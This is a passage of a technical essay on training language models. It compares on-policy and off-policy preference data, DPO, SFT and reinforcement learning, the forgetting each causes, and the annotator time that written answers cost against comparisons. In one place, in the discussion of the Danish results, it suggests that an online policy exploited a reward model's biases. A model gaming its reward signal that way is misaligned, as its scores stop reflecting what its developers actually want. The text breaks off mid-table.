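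How much this matters depends on how often the reference model already gives the best answers. Tajwar and colleagues compared many training methods on simple choice problems, small artificial language tasks and two larger preference datasets. When the reference model rarely gives the highest-reward answers, it helps to sample new answers from the policy during training and to use a loss that lowers the probability of bad answers, and doing both helps more than doing either alone. Imitating the preferred answers in a fixed dataset can be enough if the reference model already gives the best answers fairly often.

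Fresh sampling helps when good answers are rare because the model can reach them in stages. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 rarely appears in a small sample, but slightly better answers than usual do. Training makes those answers common, and answers close to them start to appear in the next sample. A fixed dataset doesn't gain these new answers as the model improves.

### What a fixed dataset leaves out

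Offline preference pairs also contain no information about answers outside the dataset, so DPO can raise the probability of an answer that appears in none of the pairs. PPO partly protects against this because it computes its KL penalty on answers the policy has just sampled. If the policy starts giving some strange answer ten times as often, that answer shows up in the sample and the penalty rises. Offline DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on the answers in its pairs.

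In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) describe a proof by Song and colleagues that, for this reason, offline methods need the dataset to cover more of the possible answers. Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap between online and offline training but doubt that it is the whole explanation. Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO narrows the gap without closing it. SimPO, which has no reference model, does well on several benchmarks. In Swamy and colleagues' own experiments, the gap remained when online and offline training used the same penalty.

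Tang and colleagues tested a simpler explanation based on coverage, that online training wins because its changing policy produces more varied answers. They saved all the data from an online run, which was 4,000 batches of 32 prompts, with two answers per prompt and the small judge's choice between them. A fresh copy of the SFT model trained on these 128,000 pairs in their original order performed essentially the same as the online run. When they shuffled the pairs first, most of the advantage disappeared, and the model did little better than one trained on the original dataset. The shuffled data came close to the online result only on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models.

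So the same pairs were more useful when the policy trained on each one at about the time it would have produced it. A further test varied how thoroughly the pairs were shuffled. A little shuffling did no harm, and performance dropped considerably only with more. This is probably the paper's most useful result for anyone buying preference data, because it suggests that the pairs can come from a recent checkpoint rather than the exact weights being trained. An experiment with a 4,000-step run can't establish how many weeks old that checkpoint can be.

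The effect may also weaken in larger models. When the policy had 11 billion parameters instead of 770 million, training on shuffled data came much closer to online training on two of the three datasets. Training on the original offline pairs also caught up, but more slowly. All the models were from T5, an older Google family, and 11 billion parameters is small by current standards.

### Learning to judge before learning to write

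Swamy and colleagues ask why online training should beat training directly on human preference pairs. In online training, a reward model trained on those pairs labels new answers from the model being trained. The advantage seems impossible, because the reward model can lose some of the human information in the pairs but can't add any.

Under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model to preference pairs and then training a policy against it provably gives the same policy as fitting one to the pairs directly. In the simplest version, there is no reference model, and training maximizes the score plus a bonus for keeping answers varied. The best policy for a score r(y) then has probabilities proportional to exp r(y). Any policy π can also act as a scoring rule, with r(y) = log π(y), and the best policy for that rule is π itself, because exp(log π(y)) = π(y). The two methods are therefore equivalent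 if reward models and policies can express exactly the same scoring rules.

Practice disagrees with the theorem. The researchers used Pythia models and a public dataset of human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model from the same SFT checkpoint, and on the same pairs, that they used for offline DPO. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, scored them with the reward model and used the best and the worst as a new pair. The loss and all the settings stayed the same. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4o preferred each model's summary to one that a person had written:

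| Training | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not given |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Fresh answers were worth about six points here without a single new human judgement.

The researchers explain this by arguing that judging can be simpler than writing. In their example, judging a route through a maze only requires knowing that a good route reaches the exit without passing through a wall, which a few examples can teach. Walking the maze requires knowing which way to turn in every cell. Neural networks tend to find simple rules before complicated ones, so a reward model trained on limited data will probably learn a fairly simple rule. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that does well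 by that rule. This procedure only has to consider policies that are best under some simple rule, while offline DPO has to search among all policies with the same small amount of data.

Some evidence supports the premise that judging summaries is easier than writing them. In best-of-N sampling, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of equal size, and a larger one brought no clear improvement. The researchers also tested tasks where judging should be no easier than writing, so the advantage of online training should disappear. When the model had to summarize each post in two words, an extra round of online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9 to 23.2. When summaries were scored by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a hidden human summary, the extra round changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352.

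Both results fit the theory, but other explanations predict them too. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers more of them and the policy has less room to drift. And a reward model that must estimate the overlap with a text it isn't given will be inaccurate, which would undermine online training whatever the reason it usually works. The researchers claim only that they found less evidence against the theory than against the five other explanations they considered.

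They are also sceptical that on-policy answers have value in themselves, given where the labels come from. One of their experiments suggests that the source of the answers does matter, though they ran it for a different purpose. In the main experiment, the human preference pairs compared answers from various models. The researchers then built a second dataset using only answers from their SFT model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. On this data, offline DPO did about as well as online DPO starting from the SFT model, probably because the offline pairs were now on-policy too, so fresh sampling had less to add. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answers' source, because the labels had also changed from human choices to GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o also judged the final evaluation. An extra round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO model.

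If the theory is right, a team with a limited number of human judgements should use them to train a reward model, then use it to label new answers from the policy being trained. The age of the human data then matters less than in offline DPO, at least until the policy produces answers that the reward model can't judge well.

### Swapping in another model's answers

The experiments so far mostly compare fresh answers with older ones. A more direct test keeps the method fixed and changes only the model that writes the answers. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) ran this test in *CROCO*, a study of preference fine-tuning in seven European languages. For each of 20,000 prompts, they sampled 64 answers from EuroLLM-9B, an open multilingual model, and scored them with a public reward model. They used the top-scoring answer as the chosen one and an answer scoring about two standard deviations below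 the average as the rejected one. They then trained EuroLLM-9B on these pairs with DPO, in one language at a time or in all seven together, and tested it on EuroEval, a collection of language and knowledge tests.

The model beat its untuned version in 10 of the 14 settings, by up to 3.6 points. When the researchers repeated the experiment with answers from aya-3B, a smaller model by another developer, the largest gain was 1.7 points, and many scores didn't change or fell slightly. They conclude that the gains require on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the model being trained.

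Put that way, the contrast sounds larger than it is, because both figures compare a trained model with the untuned one. The scores for training on all seven languages together allow a direct comparison:

| Change in EuroEval score | EuroLLM-9B's own answers | aya-3B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 |
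| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Average | +0.4 | +0.2 |

The model's own answers led by 0.6 or 0.7 points in five languages, and aya-3B's answers led in Danish and Italian. The average difference is about 0.2 points. The pattern in those five languages may be real, but it is weak support for a rule that preference data has to be on-policy.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the answers' source from the effect of their quality. Zhang and colleagues argue that the source explains the gap, but the only outside model they tried was aya-3B, which has a third of EuroLLM-9B's parameters and lower EuroEval scores in every language. In the main experiment, they had also sampled aya-3B at a much lower temperature, which makes answers less varied. If they reused those samples, the two answers in each pair probably differed less as well. An outside model as good as EuroLLM-9B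 would have made the test fairer.

Another result from the same paper reverses the usual ranking of online and offline training. On the Danish tests, offline DPO on the model's own answers gained about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the untuned model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the online policy learned to exploit the reward model's biases, since each update responded to that model's scores on the latest answers. They call the result suggestive, because it covers one language and they were limited to 16 answers per prompt. It does agree with what Malik and colleagues found. The reward model ranked sixth on RewardBench 2, but it came from the Qwen family rather than EuroLLM's, and its good score didn't make it a good guide for a EuroLLM policy that was changing as it trained.

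### Gains from other models' answers

Some well-known projects used off-policy preference data and reported no problems. Meta added public preference datasets to its own when training the reward models for Llama 2 in 2023, and saw no harm. OpenAI pooled comparisons between answers from many versions of WebGPT, an early model that looked up its answers on the web.

Both cases involve reward models, which never have to produce the answers they learn from. A reward model may benefit from training on a wide range of answers, including bad ones the current policy wouldn't give, since a later policy might give them. In the Llama 2 case, Meta used public data alongside judgements it kept collecting on its own new checkpoints, so it never tested whether public data could have replaced those judgements.

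Research on "delta learning" is harder to reconcile with the on-policy rule, because it concerns training on the preference pairs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng et al., 2025), as summarized by Zhang and colleagues, argues that the difference in quality between the two answers drives improvement. A developer can create that difference by taking the chosen answer from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model, and the paper reports strong gains even from weak data.

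Suppose, for example, that answers are rated out of ten. The model being trained writes answers worth 7, and each pair contains an answer worth 5 and one worth 3. SFT on the better answers would pull the model down toward 5. A preference loss only trains it to favour the 5 over the 3. The differences between those two answers, such as fewer factual errors or closer attention to the request, may also separate an 8 from a 7. If the model learns to improve in those ways, its answers can become better than any in its data. But if the larger model's answers differ from the smaller model's mainly in length, the model being trained can learn a preference about length instead.

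Pan and colleagues reached a different conclusion in another 2025 paper on DPO data. According to Zhang and colleagues, Pan's group found that the quality of the chosen answer matters most, and argued theoretically that online DPO amounts to SFT on the chosen answers. If that is right, a developer should get the best chosen answers available, which will often come from a stronger model. The two papers differ on whether relative or absolute quality matters, but neither result requires the answers to come from the model being trained.

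These findings seem to contradict Tang and colleagues, who got almost nothing from pairs of excellent answers and little from pairs with a clear difference in quality. Several differences between the studies could explain this, including their baselines. Studies that report gains from other models' answers usually measure them against no preference training, while studies that favour on-policy data show that it beats off-policy data. Both results can be true, and the EuroLLM experiment found some evidence for each.

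Another difference is the size of the models. Training on unfamiliar answers helps only if the model generalizes from them to the answers it writes itself, and larger models may do this better. The gap between offline and online training narrowed slowly as Tang and colleagues enlarged the policy. How much the policy changes during training probably matters too. A short DPO run changes it little, so the original pairs are still relevant, but after a long run of reinforcement learning the policy produces answers that no annotator has judged.

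Finally, whether an answer came from another model is a poor measure of how likely the policy is to produce it. Many recent models have trained on text from other models, so another model's answer can be quite probable under the policy, while an answer from the policy's own checkpoint of six months ago may not be. Researchers could instead compute the probability the policy gives each answer before training. If off-policy pairs work when that probability is high and fail when it is low, the apparent conflict between the two groups of studies would mostly disappear.

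A proper test for human preference data would have the same annotators judge answers to the same prompts, with equal numbers of judgements for the current checkpoint, an older checkpoint and an equally good outside model. The experiments by Tang, Swamy and Zhang and their colleagues all use models to label fresh answers. They are good evidence for sampling answers from the policy during training, but weaker evidence for having people judge answers from its latest checkpoint. The case for using people depends mainly on the reward model's loss of accuracy, which Tang and colleagues measured with a simulated annotator.

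## Does human-written instruction data escape that requirement?

Human-written instruction data is off-policy for every checkpoint because the model being trained didn't produce the answers. Lambert argues that this doesn't matter, because developers apply the data to a base model and the SFT loss needs no contrast. Both reasons are partly true, but they support his point about scheduling much better than they support the claim that the source of the answers is harmless.

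### Starting from a base model

A base model is a policy like any other, so the claim that "on-policy" doesn't apply to it is wrong if taken literally. A developer can sample from a base model and reinforce the good samples, as DeepSeek did in 2025 when it trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without any SFT first.

The reason works better as a claim about quality. A base model that drifts from a question about the president into gambling law gives poor answers to imitate. Even good answers of its own would teach it nothing, on average, unless somebody selected among them. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest. If the answers come from the policy itself, the average SFT step on them is

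Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all answers always sum to one. Training on the model's own answers therefore needs a filter. If only one base-model answer in 200 is worth keeping, the developer has to sample about 200 answers for each training example and find someone, or some program, to judge them. A written answer needs no such search. It is useful to a base model precisely because it differs from what that model would have produced.

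This reason applies only to the first stage of post-training, because a later checkpoint can already produce decent answers and has abilities it can lose. Most experiments on this question start from later checkpoints, so they provide evidence about later stages and leave the base-model reason largely untested.

### A loss without contrast

The SFT loss uses a single answer, so you don't need to sample a worse one from the current model to pair with it. This is convenient, but whether a loss uses rejected answers is a separate choice from where its answers come from.

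In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested all four combinations. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on chemistry questions and measured how much of its performance it kept on unrelated benchmarks.

| | Answers from the current policy | Answers from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | SFT loss on fresh correct answers | Ordinary SFT |
| Correct and incorrect answers | GRPO | SimPO |

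GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Here, SimPO, a preference loss, compared the SFT answers with wrong answers from an outside model.

SFT on fresh correct answers behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like ordinary SFT. The two methods that used the model's own answers reached the same accuracy on the new task with less damage to old abilities, whether or not they used wrong answers. The experiment covered only one task and one small model, but its design directly addresses Lambert's reason. The SFT loss doesn't need contrast, but it still does more damage when the model didn't write the answers itself.

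### Why a written answer keeps its value

The argument is correct only in that a new checkpoint doesn't invalidate a written answer. A preference pair usually records a mistake that some checkpoint made, and it becomes less useful once the model stops making it. The written sentence about scattered sunlight doesn't depend on any model's mistakes. A team can buy it in spring and train another company's base model on it in autumn, and it will still be a good target.

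Anyone can train a base model released this year on either of two public instruction datasets from 2023 after changing little more than the formatting. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote the first, Dolly, which has about 15,000 prompts and answers, and the company used it to fine-tune Pythia, an open base model. Later that year, Hugging Face published the second, No Robots, which has 10,000 prompts with answers by skilled annotators and is modelled on the SFT data for InstructGPT.

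Written answers still go out of date in other ways. Facts change, and a new model may already write better than the annotator did, in which case imitating the annotator makes it worse. But a new checkpoint doesn't by itself cause either problem. Human text was off-policy for the old checkpoint too, and the team has already accepted any drawbacks of that.

### Mistakes the writer never made

One drawback is that SFT always trains the model to continue the writer's text. When the model learns to predict the tenth word of an answer, the first nine are the annotator's, but in use it has to continue from nine words of its own. If it begins "The sky is blue because it reflects", it has written something no competent annotator would, and training on the instruction data hasn't shown it how to recover.

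Suppose the model has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake at each step in familiar situations. If it recovers immediately each time, a 100-step answer contains one bad step on average. If it never recovers, every step after the first mistake is also bad, and the average is 37. Doubling the length to 200 steps raises these averages to 2 and 114. Researchers in robotics and imitation learning have long known about this problem. One of their remedies, DAgger, lets the learner act and then asks the expert what the learner should have done in the situations it reached.

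Zhao and colleagues, in their survey of post-training, apply the same argument to language models. Training on outside text may fail to correct errors that appear only in text the model generates itself, while sampling from the current policy exposes those errors. Their argument is structural, and they don't include an experiment that measures the size of the effect. The no-recovery case is also extreme. Before it sees any instruction data, a language model has read a vast amount of text, including plenty in which someone makes a mistake and corrects it. I expect the problem to be small for a one-sentence answer and more serious in a long calculation, where one wrong line can make everything after it wrong.

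### Facts the model doesn't know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described another problem in a lecture at Berkeley in 2023. Suppose an annotator answers a question about an obscure novelist and correctly gives her birthplace, which the model never learned. SFT raises the probability of that town's name. Since the model can't connect the name to anything it knows, it partly learns to state a specific town whenever a question seems to call for one. But if the annotator writes "I don't know" about something the model does know, the model learns to withhold knowledge. Even a careful annotator can't avoid these errors, because they can't see what the model knows.

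Schulman's remedy was reinforcement learning, which scores answers that the model gives from its own knowledge. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and an admission of ignorance scores 0. If the model is right with probability p, its average score for answering is p − 4(1 − p), which is above 0 only when p is above 0.8. The developer doesn't have to know in advance which facts the model can give that reliably.

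In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues tested the central claim. They sorted factual questions by how reliably a base model already answered them, then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including ones it could answer before. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because the model had not yet fitted the unknown examples.

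The experiment supports Schulman's mechanism but doesn't show how much fabrication a typical human-written instruction set causes. It used short factual questions, while many prompts in an ordinary set, such as requests to rewrite an email, require no obscure facts. The result also limits how far written answers can be reused, because models differ in which facts they know. The same answer can be harmless for a large model but teach a small one to guess.

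### Losing earlier abilities

The best-measured drawback is forgetting, in which training on one task makes a model worse at others. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained chat models on one task at a time, either following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. They then tested the models on the other two tasks, as well as on mathematics and safety. The SFT answers came from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the researchers kept only the correct ones.

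They compared SFT with GRPO and with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that weights each sampled answer by its reward. Rewards were 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so REINFORCE learned only from correct answers, much as SFT does. Each cell gives the gain on the target task, then the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

| Model and target task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
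|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

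In several rows REINFORCE forgot less but also learned less, so the comparison is less impressive than it looks. The last row is the cleanest comparison because SFT and REINFORCE made about the same gains, yet SFT lowered scores on other tasks by 29 points and REINFORCE didn't lower them at all. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting under SFT, but the model then performed worse on the target task.

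Some of the damage was severe. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6 percent of its comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. After SFT on the arithmetic puzzle it won none, and after reinforcement learning on the same puzzle it won 42.0 percent. These figures probably overstate the damage SFT would do to a general assistant, because developers would train one on a broad instruction set that includes conversation, not on arithmetic puzzles alone.

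Lambert recounts this experiment in his book and explains it by the two directions of the KL divergence. The explanation needs some care because forward KL, the direction SFT minimizes, is supposed to preserve coverage. Chen and colleagues tested this with bell curves in place of language models. When the policy was a single curve that had to stretch toward a new target, minimizing forward KL caused slightly less forgetting. When the policy already had separate curves for old knowledge and the new task, reinforcement learning could move the new-task curve and leave the old one almost unchanged, while SFT took probability from both. They argue that real models resemble the second case. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when they moved the new target far enough away.

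### How far the model has to move

Shenfeld and colleagues propose a more general rule, that forgetting depends on how far training moves the policy, measured by the KL divergence between the old and new policies on the new task. Suppose a model gives two correct answers, A and B, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, and wrong answers with a probability of 0.6. Training it only on its own correct answers moves it toward probabilities of 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, a divergence of 0.92 from the old policy. Training it on the answers of an annotator who always writes A moves it toward a probability of 1 for A, a divergence of 2.30. Both new policies are always correct, but the second is much further from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the always-correct policy closest to the original.

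They tested the rule on a small network that had to label images of digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. The divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71 percent in their language models. They also worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's existing predictions and trained on those with SFT. This version forgot even less than reinforcement learning did, so the SFT loss can't be the cause of the forgetting. If the rule carries over to written answers, the ones that cause the most forgetting are those to which the model assigns low probability.

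The rule is incomplete, since Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 in their own runs. When they trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on general knowledge, its own earlier answers changed it less than the larger model's answers did (a divergence of 3.0 against 9.2) but caused slightly more forgetting (14.0 points against 11.9).

That result also shows that training on a model's own answers can still cause forgetting. Chen and colleagues had sampled the answers once, from the initial model, and trained on them for two epochs. Sampling new answers at the start of each epoch largely prevented the forgetting, and target accuracy matched or exceeded that of ordinary SFT. The difference may come from the gradient. Once a model always answers a question correctly, the average step on fresh correct answers is zero, for the same reason as before. Training on a saved answer, however, keeps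 raising the probability of its exact wording until it reaches 1.

The multilingual experiments by Zhang and colleagues support the same conclusion, but less clearly. They fine-tuned two chat models on answers from a public instruction set, translated into six languages besides English, and then on the highest-scoring of each model's own 64 answers. Averaged over the seven languages, EuroLLM-9B lost 6.3 points with the outside answers and almost nothing with its own. The smaller aya-3B lost 7.5 and 7.4 points, so using its own answers made almost no difference. Its low sampling temperature probably made its 64 answers very similar. DPO harmed both models far less, but its learning rate was 40 times lower than that of SFT, so we can't attribute the difference to the loss function alone.

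None of these forgetting experiments isolates the effect of answers written by people. Training on human prose might change a chat model more than training on another model's prose, because chat models now write alike. But it might change a base model less, because base models learned from human prose.

### The same loss with fresher answers

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the survey's, most clearly separates the source of the training data from the loss. The researchers wanted reasoning models to reach correct answers in fewer words. Starting from GRPO, they removed the KL penalty and the comparison with the group's average, and set the reward to 1 for a correct answer within a length limit and 0 otherwise. This leaves the SFT gradient, applied to the model's own short, correct answers. The model keeps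 sampling new answers during training, and the researchers call the method on-policy SFT.

It cut the average answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy rose from 59.0 to 59.9 percent. The average answer of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 8,199 tokens to 2,454, and accuracy dropped by half a percentage point.

They also trained the larger model with the same filter but on fixed batches of data. They sampled answers to as many questions as 50 steps of on-policy training would use, trained on those answers for one epoch, and then sampled again, seven times in all. Answers became only modestly shorter, and accuracy fell substantially. The model wrote every answer in both runs, so the result reflects how recently the answers were sampled rather than who wrote them, and even a delay of about 50 steps did harm.

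This is stricter than what Chen and colleagues found, since generating new answers once per epoch was enough in their work. However, they measured the loss of other abilities, while this experiment measured performance on the target task. The recipe also seems sensitive to its settings. Sampling at a temperature below 1 made answers too short and hurt performance, and dividing the loss by each answer's length made training collapse. Some of the harm from fixed batches may come from this sensitivity. Shortening a reasoning model's answers is also an unusually favourable case for on-policy data, because the model can already solve the problems and only has to prefer its shorter solutions. A base model learning to answer questions from human examples is in nearly the opposite position.

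### What only outside answers can add

A method that learns from the model's own samples can reinforce only what appears in those samples. Suppose a model gives a certain kind of good answer once in a million attempts. Sampling five answers to each of 13,000 prompts produces 65,000 attempts, with about a 6 percent chance of getting at least one such answer. An annotator who knows how to write such answers can write one for each prompt, giving the model 13,000 examples to learn from.

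In their survey, Zhao and colleagues make this the main argument for off-policy data. They treat a behaviour as available to a model only if it occurs more often than some small threshold. They distinguish between making new behaviours available and shifting probability among those already available. Outside answers are well suited to making new behaviours available. Zhao and colleagues add that SFT often only shifts probability, for example when it adjusts a model's style, and the case for outside answers is weaker there.

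The forgetting experiments partly support this. On precise instruction following, SFT on the larger model's answers gained about 7 points more than GRPO for both models in the table. On the arithmetic puzzle, GRPO gained far more than SFT, presumably because the models already found correct solutions often enough for reinforcement to work. Outside answers therefore help most where the model almost never succeeds by itself, such as when a base model is first given instructions, and later perhaps on a specialist task that only an expert can do. Lambert notes that two of the main uses of human data are now writing prompts and challenging tasks at the edge of what models can do.

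## How much human time does each kind take, and what does it buy?

Writing an answer usually takes longer than choosing between two. In two OpenAI projects that published their timings, it took 1.5 to 3.6 times as long. It is harder to find out how much the time spent on each task improves the model, because that requires a project in which the same people did both jobs on the same task, and few teams have run one.

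### Timing the same annotators

The best figures come from Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They wanted a model that could summarize whole novels, so they split each book into passages of about 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage, then summarized the joined summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. Annotators paid by the hour wrote summaries for SFT and compared pairs of model summaries to train a reward model.

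The researchers estimated that it took 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Including reading time, a written summary therefore took 6.5 minutes and a single comparison took 4. Annotators usually made three comparisons per passage so that they only had to read it once for all three.

| Minutes per record | Reading | Writing or comparing | Total |
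|---|---|---|---|
| Written summary | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Comparison, one per passage | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Comparison, three per passage (estimate) | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Comparison, three per passage (measured) | not given | not given | 1.8 |

The measured time was shorter than the estimate, perhaps because the three pairs typically came from only three summaries, so annotators had to read three texts instead of six.

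Writers can't spread the time spent reading a passage over several summaries in the same way. The researchers briefly asked annotators to write several summaries of the same passage at different lengths, but stopped after finding that the summaries were very similar.

Reading time matters more when the source is longer. An annotator needed over 12 hours to read a whole book and a little over one hour to summarize it. If comparing two summaries takes ten minutes after the reading, a single comparison saves only about 6 percent of the time needed to read the book and write a summary. Making three comparisons after one reading would reduce the time per comparison to about 4 hours and 10 minutes. Splitting the book into passages saved far more time than either approach, which is why the researchers did it.

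### What the hours bought

Earlier studies found that reinforcement learning on human comparisons beat SFT at summarizing Reddit posts. But the SFT data used summaries by Reddit users, who often summarize badly, which put SFT at an unfair disadvantage. Wu and colleagues had the same trained annotators both write and compare summaries, under the same guidelines on coverage, accuracy and coherence.

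They used SFT to train three 6-billion-parameter models, on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 written summaries of single passages. For each of the first two, they sampled pairs of summaries from the model, collected about as many comparisons as it had training summaries, trained a reward model and ran one round of reinforcement learning. The hours below are based on 6.5 minutes per written summary and 1.8 minutes per comparison.

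| Written summaries | Comparisons | Annotator hours | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 1,083 | About equal to the next row |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 692 | About equal to the row above |
| 20,000 | 0 | 2,167 | Clearly worse than the next row |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,383 | Best of the four |

A team that already has 5,000 written summaries could therefore spend about 540 hours writing 5,000 more, or 150 hours making 5,000 comparisons, and end up with much the same model. Once there were 10,000 summaries, 300 hours of comparisons improved the model more than 1,083 hours of writing did. The returns to written summaries were falling, and by then comparisons helped more per record as well as per hour.

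Wu's group trained the SFT models for one epoch, and they might have done better with more. InstructGPT's SFT model kept improving long after its first epoch, as judged by its annotators. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) report in *WebGPT* that tuning the number of epochs and the sampling temperature of their SFT model "closed much of the gap" they had first seen between it and reinforcement learning. But more epochs would also have improved the SFT models from which Wu's group started reinforcement learning, so it's hard to say how much reinforcement learning's advantage would have shrunk.

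The experiment covers one task and one model size. None of its runs used comparisons alone, so it doesn't show what 5,000 comparisons would do for a model that had never been trained on a written summary.

### When judging is slow

Comparing answers instead of writing them saved WebGPT's annotators much less time. The questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. To produce an SFT record, an annotator searched the web through a special text browser, quoted useful passages and wrote an answer from them. This took about 15 minutes, while comparing two model answers took about 10.

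Most of those ten minutes presumably went on checking. The full procedure for a comparison had these steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense.
2. Read the first answer and the passages it quotes.
3. Rate how far each source can be trusted.
4. Mark each claim in the answer as supported or not, and as relevant or not.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Rate the two answers against each other on several criteria, then overall.

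Nakano and colleagues made most of these steps optional 90 percent of the time. They also didn't require annotators to research the facts independently, which would have been difficult and subjective. A claim counted as supported if a reliable source backed it or if it was common knowledge. The researchers used only the overall verdict for training, reduced to better, worse or equal. They also tried having the reward model predict some of the other ratings, but its accuracy didn't improve significantly.

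A judge doesn't have to write an answer but does have to check two. Writing takes more work than checking for a summary of a short passage, but less for a factual answer with sources. For a long mathematical proof, judging could even take longer than writing a correct proof, because the judge may have to find the flaw in each of two wrong ones.

### Better than the people who wrote the examples

The slower comparisons were still useful. WebGPT's best model was a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on the annotators' demonstrations. It produced 64 answers to each question, and a reward model trained on the comparisons picked one. Annotators preferred the picked answer to a human demonstrator's answer 56 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

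Nakano and colleagues take this as a sign that the comparisons were essential. A model that imitates its annotators perfectly produces answers as good as theirs, so its answers should win only half the time. But they add that imitation alone might still pass 50 percent "by producing a less noisy policy". Suppose each annotator overlooks something different in one answer out of ten. A model that learns what annotators usually do can avoid most of these mistakes, and its answers will then beat theirs more than half the time.

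In this project, the SFT model alone probably did not match the human demonstrators. Annotators preferred the best-of-64 answers to the SFT model's answers 68 percent of the time, and to the demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these figures imply that the SFT model would have won only about 37 percent of its comparisons with the demonstrators. Reinforcement learning against the reward model gave a smaller gain. The resulting model beat the SFT model 58 percent of the time, which implies a win rate of about 45 percent against the demonstrators. These are rough conversions between separate evaluations, but they suggest that the model needed both the comparison data and the 64 attempts to outperform the demonstrators. Generating 64 attempts takes extra computing time for every question the model answers.

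More demonstrations would have been a slow way to close the gap. Each doubling raised the SFT model's score by about 0.13 on a separate reward model used for evaluation. By that measure, a model trained on twice as many demonstrations would win 53 percent of comparisons against the other. The last doubling, from about 3,100 demonstrations to 6,200, took annotators roughly 780 hours.

### How many bits a record holds

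Comparisons do well in these projects although each one contains very little information. Information theory measures the information in an event as −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the receiver assigned to it beforehand. A choice between two equally likely answers carries one bit, which is the maximum average for a choice between two. If the reward model already gives one answer a 90 percent chance of being chosen, and that probability is accurate, the choice carries 0.47 bits on average.

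By the same formula, a written answer carries −log₂ π(y) bits, which is the SFT loss converted to bits. Wu and colleagues put this at "potentially thousands", by which they probably meant the upper limit. A GPT-3 model chooses each token from about 50,000. If all of them were equally likely, each token would carry 15.6 bits and a 128-token summary about 2,000. Real text is far more predictable. If the model gives each token of a 100-token summary a probability of a quarter, the summary carries 200 bits.

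Ranking several answers at once gives more information than a single choice, but less than the number of pairs suggests. K answers form K(K − 1)/2 pairs but have only K! = K × (K − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, so a full ranking without ties carries at most log₂(K!) bits.

| Answers ranked (K) | Pairs | Possible orders | Maximum bits | Bits per pair | Bits per answer read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
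| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.6 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 4.6 | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | 18.5 | 0.51 | 2.05 |

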